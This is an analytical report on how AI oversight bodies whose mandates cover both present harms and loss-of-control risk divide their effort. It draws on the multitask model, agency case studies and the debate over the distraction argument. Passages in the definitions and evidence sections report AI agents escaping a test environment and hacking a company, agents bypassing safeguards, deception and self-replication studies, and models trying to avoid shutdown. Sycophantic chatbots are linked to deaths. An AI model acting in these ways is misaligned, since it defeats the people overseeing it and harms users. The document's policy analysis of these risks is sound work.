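# How Covering Near-Term AI Harms and Loss-of-Control Risks in One Mandate Shapes Priorities

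## What a mixed mandate is and how crowding out would show

Some public bodies that deal with artificial intelligence are responsible both for harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination or fraud, and for the risk that people lose control of very advanced systems. A body's mandate is its official list of tasks and subjects, and a mandate that covers both kinds of problem is a mixed mandate.

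The European Union's AI Act, for example, has special rules for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, lists "harmful bias and discrimination" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible risks, along with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. A recital explains a law and imposes no duty of its own, so this one doesn't require anyone to divide a budget in a particular way. But officials who apply the Act use the recital to interpret "systemic risk", and they have limited staff to cover all these risks.

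The usual worry about such mandates is crowding out, in which one category gets less attention, money or staff because the other is in the same mandate. Either category could crowd out the other. Crowding out is hard to establish, partly because the boundary between the categories is unclear and partly because a body may do less on a subject for reasons unrelated to its other tasks.

### The categories

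Near-term harms come from AI systems already in use. They include discrimination, privacy violations, fraud and psychological harm. Witnesses described several to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and sexualised deepfakes of women and girls.

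Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This definition is close to the one in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper drawing on safety engineering, presents the Code's definition alongside others. Some definitions are much narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote at the request of governments, counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it excludes anything short of catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, includes cases where people passively hand over control and no system resists them.

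*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews the definitions of loss of control in use and finds no consensus. It proposes a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. At the bottom are "deviations", which cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. The playbook also quotes a US Senate bill whose definition includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that would cover a customer-service program that grants refunds without authority. A body could therefore report the same work by the same staff as a large loss-of-control programme or a tiny one, depending on the definition it picked.

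Malicious use, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, fits neither category. It isn't loss of control, because a person is directing the system, and the damage ranges from telephone scams today to biological weapons that no one has yet built. Bengio and colleagues give it its own category and put loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability. (Their remaining category, "systemic risks", covers effects on labour markets and human autonomy, which is different from the EU's sense of the term.) A study that sorts all risks into "present" and "catastrophic" has to split malicious use between the two, and its results will depend a good deal on how it does so.

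Timing, severity and strength of evidence are separate matters, though people often oppose "near-term" to "speculative" as if every harm were either present and modest or distant and enormous. Near-term harms can be severe. In its preliminary report, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) links sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce what users believe whether or not it is true, to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. The effects of systems already in use can also be poorly understood. The panel could reach no clear conclusion about how AI is affecting the labour market.

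Evidence about loss of control now includes incidents as well as forecasts. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, lists several, including one in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped an OpenAI test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds that agents have accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Whether these incidents count as loss of control again depends on the definition. An agent that breaks out of its test environment meets the Senate bill's definition because it has exceeded its intended scope, but it meets the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* only if regaining control was extremely costly or impossible.

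The experimental evidence is weaker than the incidents might suggest, though it is also older. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate without help. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study met their standard for a stronger finding that a property was present, mainly because behaviour in artificial settings may not carry over to real use. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade is a poor guide to the agents of 2026.

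### What "AI safety" covers

Many of these bodies have "safety" in their names or founding documents, but people disagree about what the word includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the two main positions. On the "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, of whatever kind. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, think many researchers would endorse the broad definition if shown it but would still work by the narrow one, with bias, misinformation and privacy at the margins. Their evidence is a selection of definitions, research agendas and mission statements, which shows that some prominent people and organisations use the narrow definition, but not how common this is.

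Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad conception for two reasons. First, a language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from, and a definition that puts them in separate fields hides this common cause. Second, if safety means preventing future catastrophe, work on existing systems counts only when the researchers argue that its lessons will carry over to later systems. Those who make that argument are mostly people who already accept the narrow view, so experts on present harms drop out of policy discussions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that developers could talk a great deal about safety while resisting effective regulation.

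One objection is that work on catastrophic risk would lose priority under the broad conception. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, but they suspect that it does not, in which case it should not come first.

A mixed mandate is hard to run in large part because there is no common scale for comparing the merits of, say, an audit of hiring software and a test for deception in a future model. Dropping the boundary between the fields does not supply one. Uuk and colleagues point out that risks with simple causal chains build up good evidence sooner, so loss of control may look less well supported even where the danger is comparable. A body that ranks projects by evidence will then favour near-term harms without anyone having decided that it should, while one that ranks them by the size of the worst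 case will favour work on loss of control.

Governments have not settled on a usage either. According to Rough, the UK government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate". But the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the institute's mission as minimising "surprise" from rapid advances. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and classes deliberate attacks as security. A figure for "spending on AI safety" therefore means little unless the reader knows which usage it follows.

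### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose a body publishes less about discrimination than it did two years ago. Crowding out is one possible explanation. Staff who would have studied discrimination may be testing for loss of control instead, because both tasks need the same people. The familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present injustice is a claim of crowding out. The reverse is just as possible, with staff spending their time on documented complaints and postponing long-range work until next year. Uuk and colleagues address both dangers by advising regulators with limited resources not to dismiss loss of control, and not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

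The two kinds of work may also be complementary, meaning that work on one makes work on the other easier or better. Uuk and colleagues note that tests of persuasion and of autonomous replication are relevant to both malicious use and loss of control. Persuasion tests are probably relevant to mental health too, since a model that is good at changing minds may also pose a risk to lonely or suicidal users. Where complementarity is strong, useful knowledge about discrimination or mental health may grow even as fewer projects carry those labels. However, a shared method helps with near-term harms only if someone applies it to them, with the relevant users and in the relevant languages.

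Scope narrowing is a formal decision to remove a subject from a mandate or a report. Unlike crowding out, it is usually documented. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts between its 2025 and 2026 editions, and a footnote in the later edition records the change. Governments can also restrict a body's scope from the start. The UN General Assembly confined its scientific panel to the non-military domain, so the absence of autonomous weapons from the panel's preliminary report is not evidence that chatbots or deepfakes crowded them out.

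Finally, one body may do less because another does more. Bengio and colleagues present their narrower scope partly as such a division of labour, with the UN panel among the bodies that cover the broader concerns. Whether this works depends on what the other body actually does. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, which leaves gaps where people suffer harm and cannot get redress. An agency that drops a subject because it assumes the regulators cover it may therefore leave that subject uncovered.

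These explanations can be true at the same time. A formal narrowing of the mandate may make official the crowding out that had gone on informally for years, or it may be a response to a new body that does the job better. Readers can't always tell which from the published decision.

### What can be counted

Spending is the most direct measure of crowding out, since a pound spent on one test is not available for another. But shared costs are hard to divide. The UK's institute, for example, has released a testing platform called Inspect, which can run many kinds of tests. How much of its cost to assign to near-term harms is an accounting choice, so the shares could change even if the work stayed the same.

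Staff numbers are easier to find. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024 when it was still the AI Safety Institute, lists a technical team of more than 30 researchers. This headcount does not show what the researchers work on or whether any of them knows discrimination law. Expertise matters as much as numbers, because thirty specialists in cyberattacks cannot become specialists in psychological harm when priorities change.

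Counting evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to its users, measures the work more directly. But an automated questionnaire that runs in an afternoon and a months-long study with human participants each count as one evaluation. Evaluations also vary in quality, and none of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues graded had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the result to hold outside the laboratory. If a persuasion test serves two categories, the coder will either count it twice or put it in whichever category they prefer.

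Page counts are a simple measure of priorities, but it is easy to read too much into them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the section on loss of control runs to about eight pages and the section on AI-generated content and criminal activity to about five. The difference might reflect priorities, or it might equally reflect that an uncertain and disputed subject takes longer to explain than a documented one.

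Counts of named risks are the most popular measure and probably the weakest. They work at large scale, as in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database, which holds more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, each coded by the risk it addresses. But drafters can name a risk without committing any resources to it, and the count depends on how finely they divide their list. *Recital 110*, for example, lists eight items that international approaches have identified as risks. Bias and discrimination are one item, and disinformation and privacy share another. Control shares an item with intentional misuse, but self-replicating models have a separate item, and so does the capacity of models to use tools and interfere with infrastructure. A coder could therefore count one, two or three items about loss of control in the same sentence.

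These all measure effort or output, and none shows whether anyone is safer. The UN panel similarly complains that AI governance instruments rarely measure real-world effectiveness and that some measure only inputs. A body could halve its spending on fighting fraud and still prevent more of it if the earlier spending was poorly targeted.

### The missing comparison

The main difficulty would remain even with a perfect count, because spending on near-term harms can rise while its share of the budget falls. Suppose a body has a budget of 100 and spends 40 of it on near-term harms. Some years later, its budget has doubled to 200 and the near-term share has fallen from 40% to 25%. A chart of shares would look like crowding out, but spending on near-term harms has risen from 40 to 50. Spending rises whenever the budget grows by a larger factor than the old share divided by the new one. Here that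 ratio is 40/25, or 1.6, so any budget growth above 60% is enough.

The rise from 40 to 50 does not rule out crowding out, either. Crowding out is a claim about causes, so testing it means comparing 50 with what near-term harms would have received that year without sharing a mandate with loss of control, which nobody can observe. The same accounts are consistent with two different cases. Near-term funding might have doubled to 80 anyway, in which case the shared mandate reduced it by 30. Or the new money might have come only because ministers were alarmed about loss of control, in which case near-term funding would otherwise have stayed at 40 and the shared mandate added 10.

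Spending by other bodies also affects the total. If the budget stayed at 100 and the near-term amount dropped to 25, but a new regulator began spending 20 on the same harms, the public total would be 45, which is more than before. If the regulator was created but spent nothing, the total would be 25. The need for spending can change too. The UN panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI each week, and a rise in near-term spending from 40 to 50 is small if the number of people exposed to harm has tripled in the same period.

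Researchers can try to estimate the missing figure by comparing similar bodies with and without a mixed mandate, or the same body before and after its mandate changed. Neither comparison cleanly isolates the mandate's effect, because there are few such bodies and they differ in size, powers and politics, and a mandate often changes at the same time as the government, the budget or the technology.

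## What theories of divided effort predict

Nobody can observe what a body with a mixed mandate would have done under a narrower one, but economists and political scientists have theories that predict when a second task will reduce effort on the first and when it will increase it. These theories were developed for teachers, building contractors and forest managers.

### The multitask model

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why employers so seldom tie pay to results. Their leading example is teaching. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers will spend more of their limited hours on the basic skills that the test covers and fewer on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

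Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measurable task becomes less worthwhile as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may pay a fixed wage and ignore the measurements, however accurate they are. This would explain why homeowners rarely write a penalty for late completion into a remodelling contract. A builder racing to meet a deadline would skimp on courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner also wants but can't easily specify.

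A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a body puts effort e1 into task 1 and e2 into task 2, and receives rewards of w1 and w2 for each unit of effort. Its net gain is

w1·e1 + w2·e2 − ½(e1² + e2²) − g·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of work on a task is harder than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the tasks affect each other. If g is positive, work on one makes the other more costly, and if it is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper. The body increases each effort until the last unit costs as much as it earns, so that w1 = e1 + g·e2 and w2 = e2 + g·e1. Solving the two equations gives

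e1 = (w1 − g·w2)/(1 − g²) and e2 = (w2 − g·w1)/(1 − g²)

as long as neither effort comes out negative. Now let task 1 be easy to measure, with a reward of 1, and task 2 be hard to measure, with a reward of only 0.5.

| g | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The row for g = 0 also shows what two separate bodies would do in the model if they received the same rewards, a comparison we can't observe in real life. When g is 0.5, the combined body abandons task 2, although the reward for it is still 0.5, and puts the same effort into task 1 as a separate body would. When g is −0.5, both tasks get more effort than separate bodies would give them, and the task with the lower reward gains more.

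The body abandons task 2 once g reaches w2/w1, which is 0.5 here. A difference in rewards that looks tolerable can therefore lead the body to neglect the less rewarded task completely if the tasks compete strongly enough.

In the model, when one task suddenly becomes more important to the people who set the rewards, effort on the other task can fall or rise, depending on g. If g is 0.25 and w1 rises from 1 to 1.5 while w2 stays the same, effort on task 2 falls by half, from 0.27 to 0.13. If g is −0.25, the same change raises effort on task 2 from 0.80 to 0.93. A burst of political concern about loss of control could therefore either reduce or increase work on discrimination.

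One way to revive a neglected task is to reward it more, which is difficult if nobody can measure it. The other, which Holmstrom and Milgrom emphasise, is to reward the competing task less. With g at 0.5, cutting w1 from 1 to 0.5 raises effort on task 2 from zero to 0.33 but lowers effort on task 1 from 1 to 0.33, so total effort falls by a third.

Much of their analysis concerns an extreme case, g = 1 in the simplified version, in which an hour on one task is an hour lost to the other. The cost then depends only on total effort, and all the effort goes to the task with the higher reward.

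### Rewards and shared costs in an AI institute

Government institutes don't pay researchers a commission for each test, so for an AI institute, w1 and w2 would stand for things like next year's funding, a minister's interest and press coverage. *Too Many Things to Do*, by the legal scholar Biber (2009), lists the rewards and penalties that US politicians can use on agencies, such as unpleasant hearings, changes to budgets or jurisdiction, and the removal of political appointees. All of them are less precise than private-sector pay and take up more of politicians' time.

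Managers can partly counteract these rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide that work as their employer prefers. A director with salaried staff can therefore protect a task that brings the institute no credit, at least until the next budget round.

The value of g depends on what the tasks share. Shared staff time raises it. An engineer who spends March testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer can't spend that month testing whether it gives women worse medical advice. If the institute has only a few such engineers, every extra hour on one project makes the other harder to staff. Shared tools and access to models lower g. Once an institute has negotiated access to an unreleased model and built a platform for running tests, such as the UK institute's Inspect, it needs fewer resources to add a second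 kind of test than a new body would need to start from nothing.

The savings may shrink over time. Building a platform for one task lowers the cost of the other, but once the platform exists, further work on the first task saves little on the second, and engineers' hours are as scarce as before. An institute's g could therefore start negative and become positive, and a hiring freeze would speed up the change. Estimating g would require time sheets and project costs, because published output doesn't show which projects delayed or helped each other.

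Research on companies gives some support to the hopeful case. According to Texas McCombs' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, efficiency and quality move together more closely when a firm pursues both at once, and pursuing both can help it find changes that improve both. But a firm can usually see both its costs and its defects, while an institute that measures only one of its tasks is less likely to notice when a change has helped the other.

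### Agencies with several goals

Biber uses the multitask model to predict that public agencies will do too little about goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if officials share the legislature's aims, because legislators can't be sure that they do. Legislators therefore judge the agency by the results they can see, and the agency responds by favoring those results.

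His main case is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing and wildlife as well as timber and water, and in 1976 it added more explicit duties to protect soil, scenery and the diversity of species. The Service still kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. Timber is easy to count, and managers judged field staff by their timber quotas. Counting wildlife is much harder, and one researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that fully tracking yearly changes in one major bird species in one forest could cost more than a million dollars a year.

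The Service was also slow to collect information about the spotted owl after biologists raised concerns in the 1970s. This is probably the most useful detail for AI, because it shows how neglect can sustain itself. An agency has little reason to pay for measuring its progress on a low-priority goal, and without measurements outsiders can't show how badly it is doing.

Biber gives several reasons why agencies don't correct this themselves. They pay less than private employers, so they rely on a clear mission to attract staff, who may then see other duties as a diversion. They also tend to recruit from one profession, as the Forest Service did when it hired mostly foresters, whose training centred on growing timber. An AI institute that recruits machine-learning engineers worried about loss of control might come to treat discrimination as outside its job. An equality regulator with a new AI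 remit could come to treat loss of control the same way.

The case doesn't isolate the effect of measurement. As Biber acknowledges, congressional appropriations committees and the Reagan administration pressed the Service to cut more timber, and part of its budget came from timber sales. The Service might have neglected owls even if they had been as easy to count as logs. The neglect eased in the later 1980s and 1990s, partly because the Service had begun to employ a wider range of people. Still, the Service took decades to change its priorities after the law changed, a long delay for a subject that moves as fast as AI.

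*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compares a wide range of US federal agencies and finds that those with more programmes perform worse. The main reason appears to be that agencies with more programmes are more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or organisations. Staff in such agencies are less sure how their work connects to the agency's goals. Governments don't assign programmes at random, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of having many programmes from the effects of other differences between agencies.

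If this explanation is right, the number of subjects in an AI mandate may matter less than the institute's relationship with AI companies. An institute may need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model and also have a duty to publicise the harms of that company's products. These can conflict, because the institute could lose access to the next model if it publishes a damaging report, whether on a chatbot's effects on teenagers or on a model's attempts to avoid shutdown.

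### Attention that moves in bursts

The multitask model takes rewards as given, but political rewards change as attention shifts. The political scientists Jones and Baumgartner studied this in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), using records of US congressional hearings, laws, budgets and news coverage from the end of the Second World War to the end of the twentieth century. They start from the premise that people can attend to only a few things at once. Governments can handle many subjects in parallel through committees and agencies, but major changes need the attention of the president or Congress as a whole, which is much scarcer.

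Governments tend to ignore a problem while it grows and then overreact. Jones and Baumgartner find a great many tiny yearly changes in policy, few moderate ones, and more huge ones than a bell curve would have. If governments adjusted in proportion to the information they received, the changes would follow a bell curve, with many moderate adjustments. The pattern is weakest in elections and news coverage, stronger in congressional hearings, stronger again in laws, and strongest in budgets. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this order to friction. Holding a hearing is relatively easy, but changing a budget requires agreement from many people who can block it, so pressure builds for longer before the budget changes.

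Crowding out can happen without anyone choosing it. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may not when the agenda is full. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died in traffic accidents in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than died in the attacks, yet most people would recoil from moving money from homeland security to road safety. Officials who must compare a common harm with a rare and frightening one will often avoid the comparison.

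In their data, governments also rush into new areas but withdraw from old ones more cautiously, perhaps because the people who benefit from a programme defend it. If alarm about loss of control surged, a government might therefore add a programme on it and keep an existing one on fraud. The share of spending on near-term harms would fall, but the amount would stay the same. This is less likely in a small institute with a fixed budget, which may have no money for a new programme.

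Applying the theory to AI requires a judgement about what counts as one subject. If politicians think of AI as a single subject, alarm about loss of control may win time for the whole subject, and a bill on deepfakes may pass as a result. If they think of near-term harms and loss of control as separate subjects, one can take the other's place. We can't tell which is closer to the truth from data on the competition between, say, taxation and public health.

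The bursts also make before-and-after comparisons risky. Many AI institutes are only a few years old, so a researcher who compares their budgets from two different years may mistake one surge of attention for the lasting effect of a mixed mandate.

### Why theory does not fix the direction

Under these theories, the neglected task could be reducing loss-of-control risks rather than near-term harms. Near-term harms produce complaints, lawsuits and differences in error rates between groups, but nobody can count the catastrophes that did not happen. If ministers reward visible reductions in harm, near-term work has the advantage.

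If completed tests are rewarded, mental health work may lose its advantage over loss-of-control work. A test of whether a model can replicate itself produces a score that staff can compare with the previous model's. Finding out whether months of chatbot use make depression worse takes human participants, a comparison group and a long wait. The final outcome of loss-of-control work is almost impossible to measure, but some of its intermediate products are very easy to measure. Mental health work is closer to the reverse.

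The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how pressure to meet a measurable target can lead managers to override a warning of catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts how engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals recommended a delay because of cold weather. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. A delay would have meant a missed launch date that everyone could see, and nobody would have known that it had prevented an explosion. An AI institute with a publication schedule and a vague worry about a model's behaviour would face a milder version of the same pressure.

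Salience is just as unreliable a guide to which subject will come first. A famous scientist's warning of extinction makes headlines, and so does the death of a teenager who confided in a chatbot. The summer 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment could put loss of control first for a year, until election deepfakes or a fraud scandal replace it. The theory of attention predicts large swings of this kind, but not which subject will benefit.

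### The distraction argument

The best-known claim about direction is that talk of existential risk, which in this debate usually means human extinction, distracts from the harms AI already causes. In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI draws public and political attention.
2. Attention is limited.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention.

The conclusion follows only with the further premise that people would otherwise have given at least some of this attention to present harms. They might instead have given it to tax policy or football.

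*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects reasons that proponents of this view have given in the press. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that it helps companies look responsible while reducing pressure on them to fix the harms they cause, and that it gives politicians an excuse for their own failures. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI companies while warning of AI's dangers.

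The argument is therefore strongest when it is about access to decision-makers more than public concern, because it then works even if the public worries equally about everything. Legislative time and places at a summit are scarce. If a minister has one afternoon for AI and spends it discussing future systems with the heads of AI companies, people wrongly refused benefits by an algorithm don't get a hearing that day.

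Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four alleged effects of existential-risk talk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether existential-risk talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

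They accept that investment in generative AI rose steeply, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry. They also accept that executives are prominent, but point out that industries have long dominated policy debates about themselves, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. They argue that companies have reason to care about present failures that damage their brands. In 2024, for example, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses.

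Their reply to the premise that attention is limited is that it isn't always zero-sum, meaning that a gain for one subject needn't be a loss for another. They cite an earlier analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics, as shown by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding. They conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a body that worries about present harms might put money into cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, which a body worried about extinction might consider ineffective. (Uuk, who also led the review of loss-of-control evidence described earlier, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI.)

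The critique succeeds against the strong claim that existential risk has driven present harms off the agenda. It is weaker against the claim that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would, because interest in AI was rising fast in those years and could have lifted interest in AI ethics anyway. A few laws and vetoes are also weak evidence of how often legislators set a subject aside because another took up their time.

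Swoboda and colleagues don't examine budgets inside institutions, where attention comes closest to being zero-sum. The public can start worrying about extinction and still worry about fraud, but an institute's thirty researchers can't spend the same week on both. Survey experiments don't answer this question either, because they test whether reading about one danger reduces concern about the other. The relevant records would be staff hours by project, proposals that managers turned down, and tests that were postponed to the following year. If these showed no change after a surge of concern about existential risk, that would seriously weaken even the best version of the distraction argument.

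Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticizes the *Nature* editorial on different grounds. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Critics who want to set aside existential risk would then have to show that it is extremely unlikely, which he thinks they haven't done.

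This is a good reason to keep loss of control in a mandate, but it doesn't determine how much of the budget that risk should get. A risk can meet a low threshold for attention and still be a poor place to spend the next pound if nobody knows how to reduce it. Price acknowledges that money and time are finite and recommends a "joined-up approach" to short-term and long-term risks to avoid inefficient specialisation. In the multitask model, this amounts to assuming that g is negative. He may be right, but he offers no measurements to support the assumption.

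### Present harms as a cause of catastrophic risk

Another objection to the distraction argument is that near-term harms and loss-of-control risks are less separate than it assumes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, propose that some effects of existing AI make an existential catastrophe more likely. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which may not be an existential risk in itself but raises the probability of a catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which could lead to the use of nuclear weapons or the development of worse ones.

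Several of these pathways involve shifts of power. Rivalry between states over AI can discourage safety precautions and make international cooperation harder, including on dangers unrelated to AI. Technology companies can become hard for governments to regulate. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement. AI surveillance, such as facial recognition, gives states more power over their citizens. None of these pathways requires AI with human-level general intelligence.

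Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis. They describe possible causal steps without estimating how likely each one is, and they deliberately leave out most of the ways AI might reduce existential risk. A long chain of events can be very unlikely even if each step is plausible. Their argument supports studying these links, but it doesn't yet show that a pound spent on present harms reduces the risk of catastrophe more than a pound spent directly on loss of control.

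Even if the hypothesis is true, a body with a mixed mandate won't necessarily act on it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort according to the rewards and whether doing one task makes the other easier or harder. How the tasks combine to benefit the employer does not affect that division. Reducing disinformation might make the world safer from catastrophe, but it doesn't save the loss-of-control team any time. Unless ministers recognise and reward the benefit, the institute has no extra reason to work on disinformation.

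The argument could also change priorities among near-term harms. Disinformation and mass surveillance have fairly direct connections to war and political breakdown, while a hiring program that rejects older applicants is harder to connect to either. If near-term work had to be justified by its contribution to preventing catastrophe, funding would go to work on the harms with the most persuasive link to future catastrophe, and some people with well-documented complaints would get less help than before.

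### Separate teams, budgets and indicators

The obvious remedy for competition between tasks is to give them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should assign each task to just one worker and group tasks by how easy they are to measure. The worker with the measurable tasks can then have strong incentives, because that job has no unmeasured tasks to neglect. The other worker should have weaker incentives and, in their model, a lighter workload.

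For an AI institute, this would put automated tests of bias and of self-replication in one team, and long studies of users and open-ended research on deception in another, instead of separating near-term harms from loss of control. If the institute divided its staff by subject, quick tests could still displace slow studies within each team.

In the worked example, separation helps only when g is positive. If g is 0.5, splitting the body raises effort on task 2 from zero to 0.5. If g is −0.5, splitting cuts effort on task 2 from 1.33 to 0.5 and on task 1 from 1.67 to 1. An institute may be able to avoid the choice by giving each team its own researchers, who are scarce, while both teams share a testing platform and agreements with developers, which are reusable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design can't settle how much separation is best, because it assumes that an hour spent on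 one task is always an hour lost to the other. They also warn that some tasks can't be separated at all.

Governments sometimes go further and split the whole agency. In the 1970s Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Biber thinks this option has limited use, because goals are often hard to separate. Separate agencies for logging, grazing and recreation in the same forest would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would then face the same conflict. Two AI institutes would similarly have to ask the same companies for access to the same models. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating goals within an agency can also cause coordination failures, and that ranking the goals instead can lead staff to neglect the lower-ranked ones.

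A separate budget that managers can't move to other work guarantees a task a minimum level of effort. Suppose g is 0.5 and ministers require an effort of 0.5 on task 2, which would otherwise get none. Effort on task 1 then falls from 1 to 0.75, so task 2 gains more than task 1 loses. The bursts that Jones and Baumgartner describe are a further difficulty, because ministers are most likely to set a minimum when a subject is in the news, and the minimum may outlast the reasons for it.

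Protecting a team's budget also doesn't ensure good work, because a team that gets no recognition may produce reports that nobody reads. Separate indicators address this by making the neglected task visible enough to reward. Some older safety regulators do this by tracking major hazards separately from everyday injuries. In the worked example, raising w2 to 1 while g stays at 0.5 gives each task an effort of 0.67. But a crude indicator, such as a count of evaluations, wouldn't solve the problem, because the institute could meet its target with short questionnaires.

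Better indicators may depend on hiring different people. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of major actions. Biber argues that its most important effect may have come from the biologists and other specialists whom agencies hired to write the reports, because some of them gradually changed thinking within their agencies. Others ended up in isolated offices, making small adjustments to projects their colleagues had already decided on. Specialists hired by an AI institute with a new duty to report on discrimination could influence its thinking or be similarly isolated, depending on whether they help choose the tests or only comment on the results.

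When an agency won't change from within, legislators can bring in another one. Biber distinguishes agencies that act as lobbyists, commenting on another agency's decisions, from those that act as regulators and can block them. An equality regulator could comment each year on what an AI institute had left untested. This would cost little, but the institute could easily ignore it. The institute would find it harder to ignore a regulator with the power to hold up its plans, but disputes between the two would take up staff time that both need for testing.

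## Survey experiments and counts of research and attention

The distraction argument holds, in part, that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. Researchers can test this claim fairly easily by showing messages about extinction to some people but not others, then asking everyone the same questions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

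### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments between February and June 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening texts about AI as an existential threat, a second read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

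Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment measured "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two judgements, so the second experiment asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact, meaning how significant the outcome would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

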